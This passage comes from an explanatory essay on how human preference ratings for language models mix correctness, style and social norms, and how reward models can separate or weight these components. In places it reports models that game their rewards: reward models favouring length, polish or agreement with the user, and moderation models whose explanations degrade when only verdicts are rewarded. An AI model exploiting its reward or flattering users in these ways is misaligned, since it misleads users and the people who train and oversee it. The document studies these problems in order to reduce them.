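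The instability could affect what a model learns about harm. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half. They weren't necessarily better judges, because someone who rates almost every request between 90 and 100 can never be inconsistent by 15 points. A filter for consistency therefore tends to keep strict raters whether or not they read carefully. Ghafouri and colleagues say they don't yet know whether filtering would improve a reward model.

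A norm can also be stable when personal preferences are not. A rater who can't decide whether they like blunt corrections may still know what their colleagues would say about one. Krupka and Weber ran sessions in Pittsburgh and Michigan years apart, with somewhat different procedures, and found virtually no difference between the two sets of ratings. But they used a simple game about money, and students at American universities may share more norms than a chatbot's users. A developer could run the same check on model outputs by asking raters twice, some weeks apart, which correction they prefer and which one most people in a named group would find appropriate. If the answers about the group stay the same while the personal preferences change, the norm can be measured even though the taste can't. If both change, collecting more votes will only give a more precise average of answers that people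 made up when asked.

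## Can the data show that there are three components?

Anyone who adds a style term to a formula, or asks raters separately about taste and norms, has already decided which components to look for. An analyst could instead collect many kinds of score for the same outputs and use factor analysis, as Petrova and colleagues did to choose their survey questions, to estimate how many latent variables explain the scores. But different latent variables can produce exactly the same scores. When that happens, the data can't show which explanation is right, which is known as a problem of identifiability.

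### One correlation, several explanations

Suppose raters score many answers for accuracy and for readability, and an analyst rescales both scores to have a standard deviation of 1. Factor analysis treats each score as a weighted sum of hidden factors, plus a remainder that belongs to that score alone:

accuracy score = 0.8 × correctness + 0.2 × style + remainder

readability score = 0.2 × correctness + 0.8 × style + remainder

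Analysts call the weights loadings. If the factors are unrelated and also have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between the two scores is the sum of the products of their loadings:

(0.8 × 0.2) + (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.32

Now define two other factors from the same ingredients:

general impression = (correctness + style) / √2

contrast = (correctness − style) / √2

The accuracy score has loadings of 0.707 and 0.424 on these factors, and the readability score has loadings of 0.707 and −0.424. The correlation is (0.707 × 0.707) − (0.424 × 0.424), which is again 0.32. The scores are the same, but the two versions explain differently how raters produce them. In the first version, raters judge two qualities and mix them slightly. In the second, they form one overall impression and then adjust it, depending on whether the answer stands out more for accuracy or for readability. Analysts call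 this change a rotation, because it turns the axes of a graph without moving the points.

At least two more explanations give the same correlation:

| What raters do | Accuracy score | Readability score |
|---|---|---|
| Judge correctness and style, mixing them slightly | 0.8 correctness + 0.2 style | 0.2 correctness + 0.8 style |
| Form a general impression and adjust it | 0.707 impression + 0.424 contrast | 0.707 impression − 0.424 contrast |
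| Judge each quality cleanly, when the two qualities correlate at 0.47 | 0.825 correctness | 0.825 style |
| Judge a single quality twice | 0.566 quality | 0.566 quality |

Adding more kinds of score could rule out the last row. Four scores have six correlations between them, but a single factor has only four loadings to match them with, so it can fail to fit. No number of extra scores could rule out the first three rows, because a rotation leaves every correlation unchanged. Software usually picks the rotation in which each score depends heavily on only a few factors. This convention makes the factors easier to name, but it isn't evidence about how raters think.

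Petrova and colleagues had difficulty counting the factors as well as naming them. With the 30 measures from their pilot study, models with three and five factors gave impossible results, in which the factors explained more than 100% of the variation in a measure. A model with four was more stable. They had expected five, with task effectiveness separate from reasoning and understanding, but the estimated correlation between those two was 1.006. A correlation can't exceed 1, and they concluded that they couldn't distinguish the two in their data. Perhaps participants saw no difference between them, or the AI models that reasoned well also did the tasks well.

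"Style" may not be one factor either. *APM* (2026), a paper on adapting models' style to different users, reports ten rotated components for attributes of model responses. Verbosity loads mainly on one component, formality and enthusiasm on another, and politeness, as opposed to a commanding tone, on a third. An analyst who wants exactly three components would have to decide to group the first two together and put politeness elsewhere.

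### Checking facts and changing style

Information from outside the ratings can determine the axes. Suppose someone has checked how correct each answer is. If raters mix the two qualities slightly, as in the first row of the table, verified correctness should correlate at 0.8 with the accuracy score and 0.2 with the readability score. If raters judge the two qualities separately but correct answers tend to be better written, as in the third row, the correlations should be about 0.83 and 0.39. If the general impression is really an impression of correctness, both should be about 0.71. Real checks are imperfect and would lower all these correlations, but the ratio between the two would still help distinguish these three cases.

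The analyst can also change an answer's style while keeping its content fixed, as in the two-by-two experiment proposed for the loan answers. Improving the style by one standard deviation should raise the accuracy score by 0.2 if raters mix the two qualities slightly, and should not change it if they judge them separately. If better style improves raters' general impression of the answer, the accuracy and style scores should rise by the same amount.

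Neither method measures social acceptability. To measure it, the analyst needs a source that doesn't depend on how much the same raters like the answer, such as Krupka and Weber's coordination method. With several sources for each component, the analyst can also tell whether scores agree because they measure the same quality or only because they come from the same source.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

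In 1959, the psychologists Campbell and Fiske proposed a way to check this. The researcher measures each of several traits by several methods and arranges all the correlations in a table called the multitrait-multimethod matrix. For model outputs, the traits would be correctness, style and social acceptability. One method could be a form that crowd raters fill in, and another could be scores from trained specialists. A third could use a different measure for each trait: an independent check of the facts, the number of edits a copy-editor makes, and a coordination game about what most people would find appropriate.

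Three traits and three methods give nine measurements and 36 correlations. The table shows invented averages for three possible results.

| Measurements compared | Three components | Halo within each method | One shared quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same trait, different methods (9 correlations) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Different traits, same method (9) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Different traits, different methods (18) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

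The data support three components only if the correlations in the first row are high and clearly higher than those in the other two rows. Psychologists call agreement between methods convergent validity, and the lower correlation between different traits discriminant validity. The traits can still be related, since good writers may also get their facts right. The second row should not be much higher than the third, because a large difference would mean that using the same method is enough to make scores agree.

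*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied the matrix to 17 models' summaries of news articles. Three experts had scored each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, and each expert counts as a method. The correlations in the published matrix average 0.70 for the same trait scored by different experts, 0.47 for different traits scored by one expert, and 0.49 for different traits scored by different experts.

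The last two figures are encouraging because they give no sign of a halo effect particular to each expert. But the ratings barely separate some of the traits. Coherence and relevance correlated at 0.67 within an expert and 0.65 between experts, not far below the 0.76 for each trait with itself. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been rating one characteristic under two names. Alternatively, the systems that wrote coherently may also have picked relevant content. The matrix can't distinguish these explanations.

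Consistency with the article, which is close to correctness, separated well from the other traits. Different experts' consistency scores correlated at 0.74, and the average correlation between consistency and each other trait was below 0.5. Fluency, the trait nearest to style, separated less well. An expert's fluency scores agreed slightly better with other experts' relevance scores (0.57) than with their fluency scores (0.52). The experts could check facts against the article, which raters often can't do, and none of the four traits concerned social norms.

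Xiao and colleagues then fitted a model with four factors, one for each trait, which fit the scores very well, although some factors were highly correlated. A good fit means the four factors are compatible with the scores. As the researchers say, such methods indicate how many constructs lie behind a set of scores, but someone still has to work out what those constructs are.

Matrices of this kind can go wrong when methods differ more than traits do. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted the approach to test whether benchmarks that claim to measure the same concept rank language models in the same order. They used 56 benchmarks, which are standard tests for language models, and 53 models. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared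 concept did (weights of 0.275 and 0.138). When the researchers grouped the scoring formats into just two categories, scoring by a model judge and all others, a shared concept no longer predicted more similar rankings.

These were tests of models, not ratings by people, but the warning applies to ratings too. If a developer has one model judge score correctness, style and social acceptability, the scores may resemble each other because the same judge produced them. A label can also misdescribe what a test measures. Models' accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more closely with their results on reasoning tests than with their results on other bias tests. Many of BBQ's questions describe ambiguous situations where the right answer is that nobody can tell, so a model can fail through poor reasoning as well as prejudice.

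### How to run a state-trace test on model outputs

Factor analysis assumes that scores are weighted sums of underlying factors. Langsford and colleagues used state-trace analysis, which does not need that assumption, and could not reject the hypothesis that a single quality underlies judgements of sentences. There appears to be no published state-trace analysis of ratings of model outputs, so the design here is a proposal.

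The researcher would first write answers with no errors, a minor error or a serious one, each at three levels of polish. Repeating these nine types of answer across many questions would keep any one topic from dominating. The intermediate levels matter because the test looks for pairs of answers that the two scales rank in opposite orders. If even the most polished wrong answer scored below the plainest right one on both scales, that pair could not show a reversal, however many qualities raters had in mind.

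One group of raters would score correctness and another style, so that no rater's first answer could influence a second. Both scales should have the same number of points and similar labels, such as "not at all correct" to "completely correct" and "not at all well written" to "completely well written". Suppose plain right answers average 4.1 for correctness and 2.8 for style, while polished answers with a serious error average 3.2 and 4.3. The order of the two kinds of answer reverses between the scales, and the researcher would use the resampling procedure from Langsford and colleagues to test all such reversals together.

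To show that there is a third component, a researcher needs outputs that match on correctness and style but differ in social acceptability. Repeating the test for each pair of scales is not enough. If acceptability scores were simply an average of what raters thought about correctness and style, all three pairs could show reversals even though there were only two qualities. One way to get matching outputs is to keep the text the same and change the situation. For example, raters could see an accurate, well-written answer about hiring a hall that opens with a joke, presented as a reply to someone planning either a birthday party or a funeral. Separate raters who see only the text would score its style, so the style scores would be the same in both cases. If acceptability still differs, something other than correctness and style is affecting it.

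For easy questions, the test would almost certainly find at least two qualities, because most people can tell a factual error, such as a wrong capital city, from a clumsy sentence. It would be more useful to run the test twice, once with errors that raters can spot and once with errors beyond their expertise. On the harder questions, raters may have little to judge by except the writing, and their scores for correctness and style could then be so closely correlated that the test can't separate them. In that case the number of components would depend on the raters and the task, and no single experiment could establish it for preference ratings in general.

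### Programs, rubrics and a remainder

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, published in October, divide preferences differently. They ask how much of a preference a computer program can check, how much more people can put into words, and how much is left that only a model trained on the preferences themselves can predict:

preference = verifiable part + articulable part + remainder + noise and personal taste

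Their dataset contains 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements in seven fields: coding, mathematics, law and policy, academia, journalism, creative writing and humour. It defines 42 prediction tasks. The researchers used decisions that people had already made, such as which software changes a project accepted, which papers won prizes and which stories readers voted up, rather than collecting new ratings. About 16 million of the judgements are individually recorded decisions, reviews and votes, and nearly all the rest are totals of votes and other engagement.

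For each task, four automatic methods proposed criteria that might predict the outcome. Spangher and colleagues then built three predictors:

1. The first uses only programs, which might count words or run a piece of software's tests.
2. The second adds written criteria, or rubrics, and a language model scores each text against them.
3. The third, the full model, is a language model trained directly on the texts and the outcomes. It can also use the scores from the programs and rubrics.

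They measure each predictor by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen text that people did not prefer. Guessing gives 0.5. For votes on stories in a Reddit forum, the three predictors reached 0.609, 0.665 and 0.792. The articulable share is the second predictor's advantage over guessing as a fraction of the full model's:

(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 57%

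Programs alone account for 37%, and the remainder is 43%. These are shares of what the best predictor could learn, not of everything that influenced the voters, since even the full model ranked about one pair in five incorrectly.

The table gives average articulable shares for 19 of the tasks, calculated from the remainders that Spangher and colleagues report.

| Field | Articulable share |
|---|---|
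| Press releases | 89% |
| Mathematics | 88% |
| Public comments on regulations | 87% |
| Coding | 86% |
| Humour | 85% |
| Creative writing | 61% |
| Peer review | 61% |

The paper's introduction first groups humour with creative writing and peer review, at 61% to 85%, and then calls it highly articulable. Both descriptions fit a figure of about 85%, at the top of that range. Humour is unusual because people can explain what makes a joke work, but programs can check only about 30% of it. The figure for creative writing covers only two tasks, and one expert-chosen list of the best short fiction had no remainder. Across fields, choices by expert judges were the easiest to put into words and community votes the hardest.

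### Is the remainder real?

A remainder could mean that the researchers had missed some criteria. Spangher and colleagues estimated how many they had missed with a method that ecologists use to count unseen species. If a new search mostly repeats criteria that have already been proposed, there are probably few left to find. For the Reddit stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and it was levelling off at 0.668. Better instructions for the model judge added at most 0.05 across tasks, and better judges added at most 0.031. Combining the criteria in more complicated ways made no difference.

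The full model might also have an unfair advantage, because it can learn from features that predict the outcome but have nothing to do with the quality of the text. Spangher and colleagues used three kinds of test to find such spurious features. First, they scrambled the words of each text. If a score for "convincing argument" still predicts votes after scrambling, it must reflect something else, such as length. Second, they compared texts of the same kind. If horror prompts attract both first-person stories and more votes, for instance, the first person should stop predicting votes among horror stories alone. Third, they had a language model judge whether each suspect feature concerned the work itself or how it was collected or selected. To check the tests, the researchers added a footnote mark to 55% of the popular jokes and 15% of the others, and the tests detected it.

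Spangher and colleagues removed some spurious features from the texts, compared only texts that shared others, and subtracted the effect of the rest from the predictions. For the Reddit stories, the subtraction lowered the full model's AUC from 0.792 to 0.737, still well above that of the written criteria. But they report the same subtraction for 13 tasks, and the full model stayed above the written criteria in only three, including the Reddit stories. In another of the three, it was ahead by only 0.568 to 0.563. They say the subtraction is deliberately harsh, because if longer stories are often better, removing the effect of length also removes some real quality. They therefore regard the other ten results as uninformative. That is fair, but it leaves the remainders in those ten tasks unconfirmed.

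The claim that every field has a remainder is therefore less secure than the abstract suggests. The figures for gaps rest on 28 tasks, not 42. All three peer-review tasks carry a warning in the paper's appendix, two because further searching could still find useful criteria and one because its remainder did not survive the subtraction. The evidence is strongest for readers' votes on stories and how often papers are cited.

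Spangher and colleagues do not equate the remainder with "tacit knowledge", the philosophers' term for what people know but can't put into words. They say they have ruled out several other explanations but have no direct evidence for this one. No expert in any of the fields wrote a rubric for the study, and a good editor might have put into words what the automatic methods missed. The remainder would also change with a different judge or trained model. In most tasks the researchers had no data on individual raters, so they couldn't separate a shared but unstated preference from differences between people. They still suggest that the remainder reflects knowledge held by groups, because it tended to be larger where more people took part in the decision (a correlation of 0.46).

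### Why this split cuts across the other one

Correctness, style and social acceptability each include some qualities that a program can check and some that it can't. The table gives an example of each combination. The first two entries under correctness and the first three under style come from Spangher and colleagues, and the others are illustrations.

| | Correctness | Style | Social acceptability |
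|---|---|---|---|
| A program can check it | Software passes tests that it used to fail | Length | A banned word appears |
| People can put it into words | Every step of a proof has a justification | A story reads aloud without stumbles | A reply mocks the user |
| Only the trained model predicts it | An error that the written criteria miss | Voice and rhythm | An unwritten rule of a forum |

The mathematics results contradict the assumption that correctness is the verifiable part and style is the remainder. Automatic checks of correctness barely predicted which answers people accepted on a question-and-answer site, with an AUC of at most 0.55, while written criteria about clear and fully justified argument reached about 0.65. Those criteria mix correctness with style, and people can put both into words.

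Norms can also seem hard to put into words when an analyst pools groups whose norms differ. Criteria fitted to four Reddit communities together predicted moderators' post removals with an AUC of 0.606, while criteria fitted to the books community alone reached 0.837. The moderators' rules could largely be put into words, but they differed between communities.

The remainder also consists of more than one quality. Two people read 50 of the texts with large remainders in each task and described what the texts had in common. They often mentioned clear writing, a twist or surprise, and novelty. Clear writing is a matter of style, but novelty is not in itself a matter of correctness, style or social norms. Any list of three components leaves out some reasons for liking a text.

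### Useful distinctions or separate quantities?

The three components could still be worth distinguishing even if raters have no separate mental quantity for each. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which adds up five signs of a newborn baby's condition, such as heart rate and breathing. Each sign is useful to doctors because it can call for a different response, whether or not the five signs reflect five hidden variables or correlate in any particular way. Correctness, style and social acceptability are similar, since a missed error, an ugly layout and a rude remark need different remedies. On this view, the number three comes from what developers can check and change, and factor analysis could neither confirm nor refute it.

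Unlike a nurse, who can count a heartbeat without first forming an opinion of the baby, raters may score correctness partly by how they feel about the whole answer. If polished writing raises the correctness score of a wrong answer, the distinction between correctness and style is still useful, but the score doesn't reflect it. So when a developer relies on raters to measure one quality, it matters whether they judge that quality separately from the others.

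This matters much less when the developer has another source of evidence, such as a repayment schedule for the loan answer or a coordination game for social acceptability. Raters have to make the distinction without help mainly on tasks that nobody can easily check. The experts who scored the summaries' consistency separately from their other traits did have help, because they had the original articles.

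## What changes when a model is trained on the components instead of one score?

A developer with separate scores for each component can use them in training as well as in evaluation. In the loan example, they could reward Answer B's clear table and penalise its wrong sum. A reward learned from single votes may instead reflect something as simple as answer length. *AutoRule* (2025) cites earlier research in which rewarding a model only for longer answers worked about as well as training it on a learned reward model.

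### One output per attribute

The most direct design is to train a reward model to predict several scores, which the developer then combines. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset made for training such models, raters scored answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The correctness score still combines accuracy with completeness, so a short, accurate answer can lose points if it leaves out necessary detail.

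In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model called ArmoRM on 19 attributes from eight datasets. They wanted to keep information about how far apart two answers are, which is lost when people only vote for one of them.

Most of the attribute scores were highly correlated with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues corrected each one:

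adjusted score = attribute score − λ × verbosity score

They chose λ separately for each attribute so that its adjusted score no longer correlated with verbosity on a reference dataset. A small network called a gate then takes the request as input and gives each attribute a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Safety can therefore count heavily for a dangerous request and very little for a maths problem.

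However, the gate learns its weights from overall votes. If raters chose response B over response A, training shifts weight towards the attributes on which B scores higher. The attribute scores stay separate, but the weights still reflect the raters' unexplained mix of reasons.

On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two answers, ArmoRM scored 89.0 and a single-score model of the same size scored 83.6. ArmoRM started from that single-score model and had further training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the attributes. On a newer version of the test, *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* lists ArmoRM at 66.5 overall and 65.7 on factuality, while Skywork, a single-score model of the same size, reached 71.8 and 69.7. This suggests that better training data can matter more than scoring attributes separately.

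### An output that absorbs length

*ODIN* (2024) describes a reward model with two outputs, one for quality (q) and one for length (l). Their sum has to predict the raters' choices:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[(q_A + l_A) − (q_B + l_B)]))

Training also minimises

|correlation of q with length| − correlation of l with length

which pushes the first correlation towards zero and the second towards one. A further penalty keeps the two outputs from relying on the same direction in the model's vectors. The developer then discards l and trains the language model on q alone.

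The researchers tested this on comparisons from OpenAssistant, a public dataset of human ratings. Raters had preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs.

| | Ordinary reward model | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between reward and length | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Agreement with raters, all pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Agreement when raters chose the longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Agreement when raters chose the shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

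ODIN removed the correlation between score and length and reduced overall agreement with raters only slightly. But when raters preferred the shorter answer, ODIN still picked the longer one more than half the time. The figures imply that the ordinary model picked the longer answer in about 78% of all pairs and ODIN in about 73%. One possible reason is that the correlation was measured during training across answers to many different requests, so the longer of two answers to the same request could still tend to score higher. Longer answers may also have contained more of what raters usually liked.

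In one study, eight students who were told to consider brevity, among other things, preferred answers from models trained with ODIN to equally long answers from models trained with an ordinary reward. The effect on truthfulness was slight. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the starting model scored 32.7, a model trained with the ordinary reward scored 33.9 and one trained with ODIN scored 34.6.

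*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) objects that fixes for length don't address the general problem of reward models learning the wrong features. Flattery would be harder to remove than length. A developer could train a separate output to track whether an answer agrees with the user, then discard that output. But if users are right 80% of the time, correct answers agree with them 80% of the time, so a quality score forced to have no correlation with agreement couldn't match correctness. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes the alternative of training on pairs of answers that differ only in real quality.

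ODIN also needs a measurement for all but one of its outputs, because otherwise the data don't determine how to divide the reward. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, instead look for a few hidden factors that can't be negative, and report less bias towards length and style. This assumption about the factors rules out some of the alternatives that fit the same scores, but it doesn't guarantee that any factor represents correctness.

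### Separate labels for help and harm

A developer can also ask raters for separate votes. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers check each answer against 14 categories of harm, then compare pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a rater can choose a detailed reply as more helpful and a refusal as more harmless, whereas a single vote would force the rater to decide which matters more.

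Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness votes and a "cost model" on the harm labels. The cost is positive for a harmful answer and negative for a harmless one. The language model then learns to

maximise average reward, subject to average cost + d ≤ 0

where the developer sets d, and a larger d makes the limit stricter. In practice, training maximises

average reward − λ × (average cost + d)

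and keeps adjusting λ. When the model exceeds the limit, λ rises and harm counts for more. When the model is safely within it, λ falls. The developer therefore chooses a limit on harm, and training finds the weight.

Because the limit applies to the average, harmless answers can offset a harmful one. Nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +5 average −0.4, which satisfies the limit if d is zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that the method gives no formal guarantee that the trained model will stay within the limit.

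*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) reports that a model trained on both kinds of vote did significantly better on helpfulness and harmlessness than one trained on a single preference. This is evidence for rating harm separately, but harm covers only part of social acceptability, since a rude correction can be safe. The helpfulness vote still mixes correctness with style. In the serial-killer example, Dai and colleagues count the detailed reply's better structure as one reason it is more helpful.

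### Checkable rewards and the case for style

When a program can check the final answer, it can give a reward of 1 or 0 for correctness, while a learned reward covers everything else. Polished writing then can't raise the correctness reward, but the writing may get worse if nothing rewards it.

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes models trained to decide whether content breaks a rule. When the models were rewarded only for the right verdict, their explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some became almost meaningless. *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025) found similarly that models working with images and text became more accurate during training, but their answers became shorter and often incomplete. The researchers added a reward for following the required format. They also penalised answers that were too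 short, judged against the shortest correct answer among several attempts, and this penalty stabilised the length.

These results support the objection that style helps make an answer useful. In the loan example, "72 payments" is correct, but a user who expected 60 needs to see the working to find their mistake. A repayment table makes it easier to check the sum and plan the payments, and a polite opening may keep the user reading. If a developer removes every reward for length and layout, the model may stop providing them.

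The objection applies more to discarding style than to scoring it separately. A developer can stop a tidy table from raising the correctness score and still reward the table for helping the reader. They could check that it helps by testing whether users who saw the table can explain why the loan takes longer than 60 months. But someone has to decide how much weight the separate style reward gets.

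### How the weights decide the winner

Suppose that Answer A scores 1 for correctness, 0.4 for style and 0.6 for social acceptability, while B scores 0, 1 and 1.

| Weights (correctness, style, acceptability) | Answer A | Answer B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.60 | A |
| One third each | 0.67 | 0.67 | Tie |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.70 | B |

Moving a tenth of the total weight from correctness to style makes the wrong answer win, even though nobody has changed their opinion of either answer. In general,

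A's lead = correctness weight − 0.6 × style weight − 0.4 × acceptability weight

The developer could require correctness first and use the other scores only to choose among correct answers. A then wins regardless of the weights. But if a rater misses B's error and gives both answers 1 for correctness, B wins on style and acceptability. The rule also needs a threshold in tasks where correctness is a matter of degree, because otherwise a trivial error could outweigh a serious insult.

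The range of each score matters as much as its weight. Suppose a reward model has low confidence about loan interest and gives A only 0.6 for correctness and B 0.4. With the weights that previously favoured A (0.4 for correctness and 0.3 each for style and social norms), A now gets a total of 0.54 and B gets 0.76. Correctness has lost most of its influence because its two scores are closer together, although its weight hasn't changed.

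In training, the model can also write a third answer with A's figure, B's table and a polite opening. It would score 1 on every component and beat both answers under any positive weights. The weights still affect which improvements raise the total score most. Under the first set of weights, correcting B's sum adds 0.40, while giving A a perfect layout adds only 0.18. But if layout is much easier to learn than arithmetic, training may improve the layout first.

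The weights on the component scores can differ from user to user. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses the five HelpSteer2 scores to define many targets and tests how well models can adapt to each. Adapting to the user makes sense for verbosity, because some users want more detail than others, but a user's taste shouldn't change which answer is correct, such as how many payments the loan needs.

### Auditing what a reward model has absorbed

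A developer can choose sensible weights and still get a reward model that uses its outputs in unexpected ways. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) measures "feature imprint", which is how much a feature of a text adds to its reward. The researchers compared an open reward model trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of 160,800 text pairs with an earlier version that had not been trained on it. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each text for 19 features. The dataset was supposed to teach two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness. The others, which the researchers call "spoiler" features, included eloquence and positive sentiment.

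They then fitted a regression:

reward = baseline for the request + sum of (imprint × feature) + error

A feature's imprint is the number of points its presence adds to the reward when the other labelled features stay the same. Training on the dataset of human votes raised the imprint of harmlessness, a social norm, from −0.85 to 2.09. It lowered the imprint of eloquence, a feature of style, from 1.40 to 0.81, so eloquence still raised the reward, but by less.

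The reward model still disagreed with the raters on 26% of pairs. On pairs where it disagreed with them both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the raters only 34% of the time, compared with 86% on pairs where the reward model agreed with them both times. Some of the raters' votes may have been mistakes or near ties, but the two models could also share a bias.

Revel and colleagues also had another model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning. Agreement with the raters fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in how positive the texts sounded had a significant effect. For example, making a rejected answer more positive raised the odds of a new disagreement by about 12%. The audit depends on GPT-4 Turbo's labels, some of which changed when the researchers used other models, and it can't detect unlabeled features.

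Sparse autoencoders, like the one Movva and colleagues used, don't need a list of components. The reward model in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* multiplies the strength of each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so a developer can edit one weight directly. When the researchers changed the weight of a safety-related feature, the scores of preferred answers to safety questions rose and other scores barely changed.

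In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) used such features to study preference training. They left two of Google's Gemma 2 models unchanged and trained a small add-on (an adapter) to turn the models' features up or down. A language model sorted the features into groups, including "style" (such as punctuation and lists) and "alignment" (such as honesty, ethics and safety). In the table, a lower training loss means a better fit to the preferences.

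| | 2B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| Change in style features' share of active features | +155% | +256% |
| Change in alignment features' share | −44% | −54% |
| Training loss with the full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Loss after cancelling its changes to style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Loss after cancelling its changes to alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| TruthfulQA score with the full adapter | 56.1 | 62.1 |
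| TruthfulQA score when trained without style features | 60.1 | 62.8 |

The adapter fitted the preferences mainly by changing style features. When Ferrao and colleagues trained new adapters that couldn't change these features, truthfulness improved by four points in the smaller model and less than one point in the larger.

This doesn't show that preference training in general mostly strengthens presentation. The adapter badly damaged the models. The 9B model's score on a maths test fell from 75.7 to 0, whereas a version with ordinary preference training scored 77.8. Removing the style features raised the 9B model's score only to 18.6 and lowered the smaller model's score. The preferences also came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of ratings by AI models, so the result may reflect how AI models rate outputs more than how people do.

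Not all of a reward model's errors come from style. *HARVE* (2026) compares the direction in a reward model's vectors that corresponds to a type of error with the direction for presentation. The cosine between them is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.79 for one type of error in a small model (15 errors) and 0.18 for another type in a larger model (3 errors). These samples are small, but the results suggest that removing style would fix some kinds of error much better than others.

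### Who should set the weights?

An audit can show that a reward model gives style a lot of weight, but not whether that is too much. The answer depends partly on why raters' opinions should count at all. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that raters can have:

- Extension: raters apply the designers' judgement to cases that the designers have no time to judge. Designers can overrule them freely.
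- Evidence: raters provide information about a fact, or about what a community believes or prefers. Designers who ignore good evidence are being irrational.
- Authority: raters help decide what the system should do because they represent the public. Their decision counts even if the designers disagree with it.

The raters' role, such as applying the researchers' judgment or representing the public, affects who should rate and how to combine the ratings. In OpenAI's InstructGPT project, raters mostly applied the researchers' judgment. The researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. That screening would make no sense if the raters were supposed to represent the public.

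Coyne assigns roles to factual accuracy, style and offensiveness. Extending offensiveness to social acceptability as a whole is an inference, although he also mentions whether a tone is culturally appropriate. The row for comprehension is entirely an inference.

| Component | Role | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Evidence about facts | Choose raters who know the subject |
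| Style | Extension, perhaps with evidence about customers' tastes | Choose raters who share the designers' judgement |
| Social acceptability | Evidence about a community's views | Choose a representative group and keep the spread of answers |
| Comprehension | Evidence about the reader | Test people like the intended users |

Coyne recommends collecting ratings for each quality separately, with different raters and instructions. A general request to choose helpful, truthful and harmless answers leaves raters unsure whether to apply the company's standards, the public's or their own.

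A majority vote can get facts wrong when raters share a bias, though Coyne thinks it may be enough. He also gives designers the main say over style, partly because the product is theirs. That is reasonable for choosing between a lively and a neutral tone, but less so for layout or technical language that determines whether a user can follow the answer.

Coyne leaves open how to weigh the qualities against each other, and suggests asking which of the three roles (evidence, extension or authority) should decide. By his own criteria, evidence alone can't settle the question. A survey could show how much accuracy users would give up for courtesy, but reasonable people will disagree about how much they ought to give up. He considers extension or authority suitable for such questions. A company could therefore set the weights itself for matters such as tone and length, and ask a representative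 panel to decide when a model may soften or withhold an accurate answer because people would find it offensive. If the company then removes panel members who disagree with it, it is really using extension. Coyne warns that presenting such a process as independent can make the company appear less responsible for harm.
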